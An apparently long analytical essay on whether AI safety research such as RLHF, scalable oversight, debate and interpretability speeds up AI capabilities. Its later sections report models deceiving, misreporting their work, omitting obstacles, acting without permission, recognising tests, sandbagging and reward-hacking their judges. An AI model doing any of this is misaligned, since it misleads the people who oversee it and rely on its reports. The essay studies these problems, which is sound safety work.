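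In *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends, reports that the average safety article has 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The data cover about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. They show that other researchers notice safety work, but not who cites it or how they use it. A field can have a high average because its members cite each other, or because a few papers are famous. The safety average also combines subjects as different as algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, so it cannot be used to rank them.

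Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship instead, partly because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. Among authors of 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. Their data leave out capability research, but the same method could show whether safety researchers also write capability papers, though it would miss ideas that spread through reading. For example, it would connect the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers through Tri Dao, who co-wrote all three, but it would find no direct link between H3 and the Anthropic paper, which have no authors in common.

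The closest work to the missing study covers only research on interpretability and analysis. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation network of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences on language processing. They found that most citations to this research came from outside the field, with papers on efficient methods and large language models among those citing it most often. Their definition of the field covers any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, and most of that work has no particular connection to safety.

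They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners. Most respondents thought that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without this research, but not impossible. Those who worked on it rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Of five subfields, respondents thought it mattered least to the engineering of large language models, where 31 percent called it unimportant, and more to work on reasoning and bias. These answers make a large externality from the whole area less likely, though they don't rule out a few influential exceptions.

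### How tracing goes wrong

Citation counts overstate influence when authors cite a paper out of courtesy or to show that they know the field. Mosbach and colleagues read and classified 556 papers and found many new methods that depended on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from outside interpretability tended to cite those findings without being driven by them. Counting every citation equally would therefore exaggerate the effect of interpretability research on the most influential work.

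Unpublished use can make a safety paper's influence look smaller than it is. A company can adopt a safety method without telling anyone, and ETO's data omit non-public research. Mamba's use in Nemotron is traceable because NVIDIA describes its architecture and releases its models openly. If a company with a closed model used the same idea, outsiders might never find out. Product reports also tend to cite the latest version of a method rather than earlier ones, so a search for direct citations to a safety paper can miss a connection several steps long.

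Independent discovery is hard to detect from citations. Two teams may arrive at the same idea separately, and the later one may cite the earlier one only because a reviewer asked for it. Dates can rule out some claims of influence but can't confirm any. Interviews, early drafts and code histories are better evidence of where an idea came from, though people may remember its history as simpler than it was.

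The choice of what to trace introduces another bias. Induction heads make a good example because the chain is unusually well documented and ends in a product. This trace is probably not typical, since Mosbach and colleagues found that among papers strongly influenced by interpretability, new architectures and pretraining methods were less common than work on bias and reasoning. Someone who collects only such cases will conclude that safety research often advances capabilities, while someone who collects only forgotten papers will conclude that it rarely does.

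A fairer comparison would trace every paper in a random sample from each area, all from the same year, including those with hardly any citations. If none of 50 papers reached a product, the true share would probably be below 6 percent. But rare successes could account for most of an area's externality. If one paper in a hundred has a large effect, a random sample of 50 will include no such paper about 60 percent of the time.

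Tracing backward from a current AI system can catch these cases. A researcher lists the system's main components and looks for the origins of each, without deciding in advance which safety papers matter. This method leads from Nemotron 3 through Mamba to the induction-heads paper, and from ChatGPT directly to RLHF.

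## Preference learning

RLHF has had more commercial use than any other safety method, and safety researchers have argued for years over whether developing it was a mistake. The answer depends on how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how long AI companies would have taken to develop something similar.

### How RLHF works

A raw language model only continues text. If someone types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Developers usually begin by having people write good answers to sample prompts and training the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. RLHF then adds three steps.

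1. Comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person ranks them. Ranking takes less time than writing an ideal answer, and people can often judge work that they couldn't do themselves.

2. A reward model. Developers train a second network to predict the rankings. It gives each answer y a number r(y), and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

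 σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

 The loss, which training tries to make small, is

 loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a wrong prediction causes a larger correction.

3. Policy training. The policy is the language model itself. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy is trained to maximize the average of

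 r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

 where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this step began.

The second term in the last formula penalizes the policy for moving too far from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people ranked. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift toward strange answers that score highly but that no one would like.

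### Why people's preferences reward capability

The loss does not distinguish safety from capability. For example, a rater might choose the working answer to a programming question, then on the next prompt choose a refusal over instructions for making a poison. Both choices train the same scalar reward r, so training on it makes the policy both more competent and more cautious. Benchmarks for preference learning also mix the two, which is why MT-Bench scores correlate closely with general capability.

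The size of the direct externality depends on which capabilities one measures. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model's average score on a set of multiple-choice exams rose from 73.7 percent before RLHF to 74.0 percent after it, so RLHF added almost nothing to GPT-4's knowledge. RLHF also made the model's confidence less reliable, with calibration error on a set of MMLU questions rising from 0.007 to 0.074.

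Helpfulness and instruction following are also general capabilities, and RLHF improves them a great deal. A model that has learned an answer but doesn't give it is of little use to a customer, or to a researcher who wants help building the next model. The direct externality of RLHF is therefore a large gain in usefulness with little gain in knowledge.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF in its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognize but hard to define with a formula.

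The result was surprising because most machine-learning researchers had thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. Christiano considered using artificial feedback for the first project, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Christiano had wanted to move to language models from the start, but an early prototype in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. A follow-up on summarizing text was polished enough that some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products.

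That effort produced InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, RLHF therefore improved answers, as raters judged them, more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took less than 2 percent of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

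The comparison somewhat overstates RLHF's advantage, because simpler methods could close part of the gap. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Supervised fine-tuning alone also beat GPT-3. RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation until Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text back into training.

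In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained on conversations in nearly the same way, starting from a newer model. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

### The dispute of 2023

Christiano published a defense of his RLHF work that same January. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the online forum LessWrong, replied in the comments. He is the critic who estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

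Habryka and Christiano disagreed first about what had made ChatGPT successful. Habryka thought RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano put more weight on other changes. OpenAI had built ChatGPT for the public rather than programmers and made it easy to access, and the underlying model had improved since 2020 without most people noticing. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. Habryka doubted this because good dialogues are laborious to write and give developers less control over details, such as whether a chatbot makes the kind of offensive remarks that had ruined earlier ones.

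Comparing two OpenAI models from 2022 is a rough test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on written demonstrations and the answers that raters had scored highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano saw comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. One commenter found text-davinci-002's dialogue unimpressive and ChatGPT's much better. Others pointed out that the models might also differ in ways unrelated to RLHF, such as their pretraining data.

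In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka took this behavior as evidence for his position, because an outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained the chatbot without RLHF. But the guess was unconfirmed, and another commenter blamed poor training data, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that better supervised models didn't.

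*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) later gave Christiano's position firmer support. A model fine-tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF, gave answers that people judged at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of cases. The two models had different starting points, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It also concerns typical answers, while large companies worry at least as much about the worst ones. A commenter on Christiano's post suspected that RLHF's main advantage was in improving those worst answers. Supervised training might have been enough to excite the public, as Christiano thought, but not enough for a cautious company to release the product.

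Christiano initially called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, partly because ChatGPT had closed a gap between what people believed about language models and what the models could do, and something else, probably the release of GPT-4, would soon have closed it anyway. He suggested asking how many dollars of investment moved forward, and by how long. But once Habryka explained that the figure was a share of all spending on AI, including inside companies such as Google, Christiano said he was probably happy to agree.

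Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up advanced AI. Christiano thought that not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought 8 to 16. Most of the difference comes from Habryka's guess that each dollar ChatGPT attracted sped up advanced AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. Christiano had estimated that a lasting 2 to 5 percent increase in investment would speed up advanced AI by one or two weeks. Multiplying that by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's range. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Microsoft and Google.

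RLHF accounts for only part of either estimate. If it deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, as Habryka thought, its share is between a few days and about eight weeks. Christiano would give it less than half of the credit.

#### Would others have developed it?

Christiano called RLHF increasingly "overdetermined", while Habryka could point to only one other laboratory, Anthropic, that had built it before ChatGPT. Habryka overlooked Sparrow, a dialogue agent DeepMind trained with RLHF and described in September 2022. But Sparrow is weak support for Christiano's claim, because Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model work on RLHF, had moved to DeepMind and was a senior author of the Sparrow paper. The three known programs therefore had overlapping founders, and all three involved people who worked on safety. Meta released Llama 2, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in July 2023. This suggests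 that a large company needed at most eight months to copy the method after seeing a successful product, but it doesn't show how long companies would have taken to try it without one.

Habryka also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had once doubted RLHF would matter much commercially. The reasoning was that if it did, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. ChatGPT is a strong counterexample to that kind of reasoning. Companies may have no researchers in an area because its results are worthless to them, or because they haven't noticed the value yet.

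#### The overhang argument

Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time, because he expected later catch-up to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. He thought people would have kept underestimating language models, so investment would have grown more slowly at first. Once they realized what the models could do, they would have spent heavily, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt. The unused potential that builds up during such a delay is called an overhang. Christiano would prefer the first transformative AI to come from a training run that costs $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending has less room to increase suddenly when it is already that high.

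A commenter objected that using the delay to agree not to rush afterward would be better still. The commenter also doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment research easier, because it would be harder to trust and equally available to reckless developers. Neither side had data, and the size of an overhang is very hard to estimate in advance.

The overhang argument does little to change which areas have the largest indirect externalities. An overhang would shrink the effect of any work that speeds up or slows down AI by changing investment, whether the work is on RLHF, interpretability or anything else. The argument is therefore a reason to worry less about indirect externalities in general.

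### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

In a footnote added later, Christiano estimated that his involvement in RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called this a wild guess. The two figures are consistent, since 0.2 to 0.5 percent of four years is about three to seven days.

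The estimate is for one person, not for everyone who worked on RLHF, and it includes some language model work unrelated to human feedback. It also probably understates what followed, since the money that ChatGPT attracted came after 2020. The estimate is therefore consistent with a figure of several weeks for ChatGPT.

Christiano adds that losing a week mattered little, because few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. This assumes that safety work grows in response to AI progress. If ChatGPT had come a week later, the surge of interest in safety that followed it would also have come a week later, and the extra week would have been uneventful. But some safety work, such as training students and passing laws, takes a fixed amount of time however fast AI progresses. For that work, an acceleration in 2018 takes away a week just before dangerous systems arrive, when many more people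 could have used it.

He was more worried about staff. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that some of them had helped to train language models at all, but that people exaggerated even this role. Google researchers with no special interest in alignment invented the Transformer, and Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to predict text had no connection to alignment either.

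### AI feedback, direct preference optimization and checkable answers

Later methods made preference learning cheaper. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model instead of people to judge which answers were less harmful, based on a short list of written principles. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that AI feedback could work about as well as human feedback. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI judgments to those of a supervised model 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a model trained on human judgments.

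*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty in RLHF gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + c

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The RLHF loss uses only the difference between two rewards, so c cancels out:

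loss = −log σ(β·log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Developers can minimize this objective on a fixed set of comparisons, without reinforcement learning. The method needs less computation and expertise than RLHF, so small teams quickly adopted it for openly available models. Efficiency is a general capability, so this gain is a direct externality. The method does not make the comparisons a better guide to safety.

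Much of the gain in reasoning since 2024 has come from training in which a model attempts a math problem or a program and a computer checks the result, so no one has to state a preference. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is one of the few papers to report how much each kind of training was used. The developers used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because with longer use the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model. An earlier stage had relied on rewards that a program could compute. NVIDIA similarly trained Nemotron 3 Nano on checkable tasks first, then used RLHF to improve its conversation.

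The leading companies seldom disclose how they divide their training, so there is no reliable industry figure for preference learning's share in 2026. Judging from the open models, preference learning seems to have become the smaller part of reinforcement learning, and companies seem to use it mostly for tone, helpfulness and caution. If so, improving it probably adds less to general capabilities than it did in 2022. Lead times should also be shorter, since every large developer now has a team working on it.

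RLHF may still deserve some credit for the newer training. It gave companies the software and staff to run reinforcement learning on language models before they had checkable tasks to use it on. But reinforcement learning was already a large field, with well-known successes in games, and its researchers would have had an obvious reason to try it on mathematics and code.

Projects within preference learning also differ in how much they benefit safety. Christiano himself rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He favors work on failures too rare or too serious to learn from after release, on tasks where people can't easily judge the answer, and on cases where a model seems to have information that it doesn't give its users. Such projects more plausibly benefit safety than another general gain in helpfulness does, though some would also make products more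 useful.

### Alignment tests as a condition of release

Preference learning now affects whether a company can release a model. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI reports that it used the time to secure its training systems and to strengthen its alignment training and the thresholds that models have to meet. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer, and restarted one of them on August 28. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

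The next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed to meet OpenAI's standards. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

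OpenAI expected the model to handle more complex tasks with less help, so none of these failures came from a lack of skill. Better alignment training could therefore have let OpenAI release a more capable product sooner, an indirect externality of the kind Critch predicted. The effect would have been small in this case, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and customers waited roughly a month or two for a successor.

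The standard also seems to allow known problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI released it anyway. Two decisions are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with requiring that a new model not be much worse than the last. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so its scores may be less reliable predictors of its behavior in use.

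It's unclear how much ordinary preference learning could reduce misreporting. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), people judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF under a time limit. The training did not make the model more accurate, but people became more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks. A rater who sees only a model's account of its work may reward a false account that reads well, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would reinforce the model's tendency to write such accounts.

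## Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is meant to help raters check a model's answers, so that they don't reward a false account because it reads well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes the goal as letting people give accurate training signals to superhuman AI. This goal implies a capability externality, because developers train models on judgments of their answers, and better judgments can produce a more capable model.

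Suppose a model answers 30 percent of a set of hard questions correctly, and a judge approves 80 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Only 46 percent of the approved answers are correct, so training rewards more wrong answers than correct ones. If an AI assistant helps the judge cut wrongful approvals to 20 percent, the correct share rises to 63 percent. This makes the judge harder to fool, which is the safety goal, but it also teaches the model more about the subject of the questions. Conversely, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model got worse at complex reasoning when it exploited flaws in its helpfulness reward model.

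### AI critics

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code. OpenAI paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as a code reviewer would. It also asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell a correct critique from a merely plausible one.

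The human reviewers in the comparison came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the hidden bugs. On code with naturally occurring model errors, raters preferred its critiques to the human ones 63 percent of the time. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs than the human reviewers did. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

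The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down by a similar amount only 6 percent of the time. The two groups of answers differ because the critic selected the first group, and confident critiques may have swayed some reviewers. Even so, a company could use a tool like this immediately to clean its training data.

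McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching CriticGPT at finding hidden bugs just by building a larger model would take about 30 times as much pretraining compute. This is a large gain in one skill, but it doesn't show that the critic is better at anything else. They did not retrain an assistant on the corrected data because the experiment would have cost too much, so they assume, rather than show, that a better judge would lead to a better model.

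### Process supervision

Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, even if the model reached it through bad reasoning. Process supervision gives feedback on each step. Its supporters expect this to make the model's reasoning easier to follow and give the model fewer ways to exploit the reward.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), an OpenAI paper, compared reward models trained on feedback about each reasoning step with ones trained on feedback about final answers only. Human labelers marked each step of a GPT-4 model's solutions to math problems as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first error. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team mostly showed labelers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, since those exposed its mistakes. In smaller experiments, a similar selection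 method made step-by-step feedback about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the results:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with four steps rated 0.95 each scores 0.81. One with three steps rated 0.99 each and a fourth rated 0.5 scores 0.49, so a single weak step is enough to make the whole solution score low.

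To test the reward model, the team had the GPT-4 model write many solutions to each problem and let the reward model pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On 234 questions from exams newer than the model's pretraining data, it succeeded on 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 percent for choosing the most common answer.

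Lightman and colleagues say that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. They welcome this because it makes companies more likely to adopt the method. The same result is a direct capability externality in Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, even though the team never used rewards from process supervision to train the model that writes the solutions. A ranking therefore has to count the result as both a safety benefit and a capability externality.

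Other developers had trouble using the method in training. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. It also concluded that a learned judge of steps would inevitably lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's errors. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process reward models as the main reward for the same reason. The 2023 method therefore probably had a smaller externality than its test scores suggest.

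Scalable oversight research may have advanced capabilities more through the people who worked on it. OpenAI later listed Lightman, Kosaraju and their coauthor Karl Cobbe among the foundational contributors to o1, its first reasoning model. But "Let's Verify Step by Step", their 2023 paper, was at least as much about mathematical ability as about safety, so they might well have done similar work even without a safety motive.

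### Debate

Debate relies on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, even when the judge is weaker than the AI systems arguing. Human judges seem to benefit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single AI advocate made no significant difference. Results for AI judges were mixed, with accuracy rising from 84.8 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2 and falling from 85.3 to 78.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

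Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps AI judges. They had weaker models judge stronger ones' answers to programming and logic problems, and debate helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong answers. Dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be nearly as useful to a judge as a full debate.

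These experiments test judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also trained a model on the judge's verdicts. A Gemini model solved competition-style math problems, and a weaker model acted as the judge. In the debate version, the Gemini model also played a critic that attacked the solution. The critic's reward was 1 − r, where r was the solver's reward.

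| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened later in training, when the model trained with the judge alone learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

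The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The solver got better at math because the judge was harder to fool, so the safety gain and the capability gain are hard to separate in this experiment.

### Model judges in current training

Companies now use AI judges widely in post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a product. Many of the judges follow a rubric, or list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as

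r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and citations 0.3, an accurate answer with no citations earns 0.7.

Four developers' reports show the range of uses: *Gemini 2.5* (2025), *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026).

| Report | Use of AI judges in training |
|---|---|
| *Gemini 2.5* | Rewards from generative models, alongside rewards that can be verified |
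| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Models that check science and math answers, compare open-ended answers with a reference, and grade research reports against a rubric |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The model grades attempts at hard-to-check tasks with the help of rubrics, and training improves its grading along with its answers |
| *Nanbeige4.2-3B* | Rubrics score each turn of an agent's work, for example on whether it used its tools correctly |

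DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward models of RLHF and needs only a small set of human annotations. Nanbeige's rubrics bring back process supervision in a coarser form, using turns in an agent's work, which are easier to define than steps in an argument. It is harder to establish how much these judges add. In tests for Step 3.5 Flash, model-based checkers beat a simple rule-based one by an average of 2 percent on science and math tasks. The Gemini report attributes its gains to a mix of better data, more computation and better algorithms.

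The closest match to oversight research is a math system. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs and score them 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws, so they trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real. They then used the verifier to train a proof writer that also had to grade its own work. Leaving aside a formatting check, its reward was

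R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of self-assessment)

In training, a worthless proof that the writer calls perfect earns a reward of 0, while the same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24. This rewards admitting failure, which is a safety benefit. The system also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. In the last two rounds of training, automated checks replaced human labeling entirely.

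Shao and colleagues present this work as research on mathematical reasoning, and they cite none of the work on critics, debate or process supervision described above. A paper can be influenced by work it doesn't cite, but this capability team seems to have reached similar ideas independently because it needed them. If so, lead times are short for judges that raise accuracy.

### From oversight experiment to science exam

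The GPQA benchmark has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou et al., 2023) reports that experts answered 65 percent correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, even with web access and more than half an hour per question on average. This gap lets researchers have non-experts supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, then check the non-experts' decisions against the experts' answers.

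The same features make GPQA a good exam, since its questions are hard, people can't easily look up the answers, and a program can grade them. Anthropic reported GPQA scores when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, and that September OpenAI used the Diamond subset, which keeps the most reliable questions, to show that o1 could outscore experts with PhDs.

GPQA has since become a way to measure what better judges add to capability. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on rewards from five AI judges and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed its scores. A method that gave more weight to confident judges and skipped answers on which the judges disagreed beat any judge used alone on GPQA Diamond.

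GPQA became less useful for oversight research as models improved, because a model that already knows the answers cannot simulate a supervisor who doesn't. When Elasky and colleagues looked for test questions in 2026, they found that most available benchmarks were either too easy for current models or unreliably labeled. Human non-experts can still act as supervisors on GPQA if they haven't seen the answers. Oversight researchers also gained an argument for their work, since McAleese and colleagues cite models' success on such questions as evidence that typical people can no longer consistently judge AI output without help.

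GPQA gave developers a target, but it probably accelerated capabilities progress only slightly. Developers had strong reason to write harder exams once models did well on the old ones, and the DeepSeek-V4 report lists several other exams, including MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

### Late-stage capability work or a necessity?

Ngo predicts in *Defining alignment research* that scalable oversight will supply training data once people can no longer label answers correctly without help, which comes close to calling it late-stage capability work. The debate experiment fits this prediction. Where correct answers were available, training on them worked better than debate, so a company would have little use for debate there. The capability gain comes in tasks without known correct answers, such as open-ended research. The externality should therefore grow as models pass human skill, and it would be largest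 in work that could speed up AI development.

McAleese and colleagues argue that scalable oversight is necessary because AI systems will keep getting more intelligent and people will not, so people need help to reward the right behavior. This argument for the safety benefit, S, is convincing. Without that help, a company that trains on tasks nobody can check will get a model that has learned to fool its judge. But the argument doesn't show that the acceleration, A, is any smaller. The alternative is to avoid training on such tasks, which few companies would do unless forced.

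Both claims can be true, so the choice between projects depends more on counterfactual impact. Companies are already building automated judges for profit, so one more safety researcher working on them would change little, for better or worse. Helping human judges looks more neglected, because companies are trying to replace them. The results of Carro and colleagues suggest that it may also be the more promising use of debate.

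### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

Oversight methods that work on a model that errs only because tasks are hard may fail on a deceptive model, which could choose the errors its judge is least likely to notice or do badly in training on purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that debate training can limit the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, but only if the model does not deliberately underperform during training.

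Some of the research above bears on deception. The bugs in the CriticGPT study resemble sabotage because a person hid them and tried to get them past a critic. Kenton and colleagues instructed their model to behave badly and found that training still raised its accuracy, with a larger gain under debate. But an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to train away than an aim the model has acquired on its own.

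Work on catching deliberate flaws should have a smaller direct externality than work on accuracy, because a competent model can still be deceptive. Some externality remains, since a better bug finder helps programmers and, as McAleese and colleagues note, could help attackers.

Developers have adopted the accuracy methods. There is much less public evidence that they use oversight methods against deception, though companies may keep such checks private. The clearest example is OpenAI's automated code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes it as a check on severe flaws that AI-written code may contain, "whether accidentally or intentionally". In a talk with the same title, Maja Trębacz (2025), who had also worked on CriticGPT, said that the tool reviews every code change OpenAI's staff propose internally and that more than 80 percent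 of developers' reactions are positive.

Those reactions show that programmers find the reviewer useful, but not that it would catch sabotage. The same model writes and reviews the code, so a model that deliberately inserted a flaw might also approve it. AI now writes code faster than people can check it, so a trusted reviewer lets a company use more of that code, including in its AI research. This is an indirect capability externality, and it exists even if the reviewer never catches a deliberate flaw.

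## Interpretability

Interpretability research might catch deception that a judge who sees only a model's answers would miss. In 2020, Critch predicted that companies would need this research so much that a lack of it would delay product development. Two years later, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that it had not helped anyone fix weaknesses in models and was having no impact on capabilities research. Their assessment covered only the record so far, so it is compatible with Critch's prediction.

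### How the two judgments have aged

The 2022 verdict was out of date by the end of that year, when Fu and colleagues used Anthropic's work on induction heads to design the H3 layer. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that long study of attention mechanisms has led to numerous fundamental improvements. That study included work on attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. The essay concedes that such analysis can be informal and intuitive, unlike most work called interpretability. Someone who counts only structured analysis as interpretability could still defend the 2022 verdict as roughly right for its time.

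Critch was right that companies would want interpretability. One reason, according to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, is that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, and opaque models' decisions are not. The interpretability startup Goodfire reported in October 2025 that it had put probes into production at the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will examine its models from inside the company.

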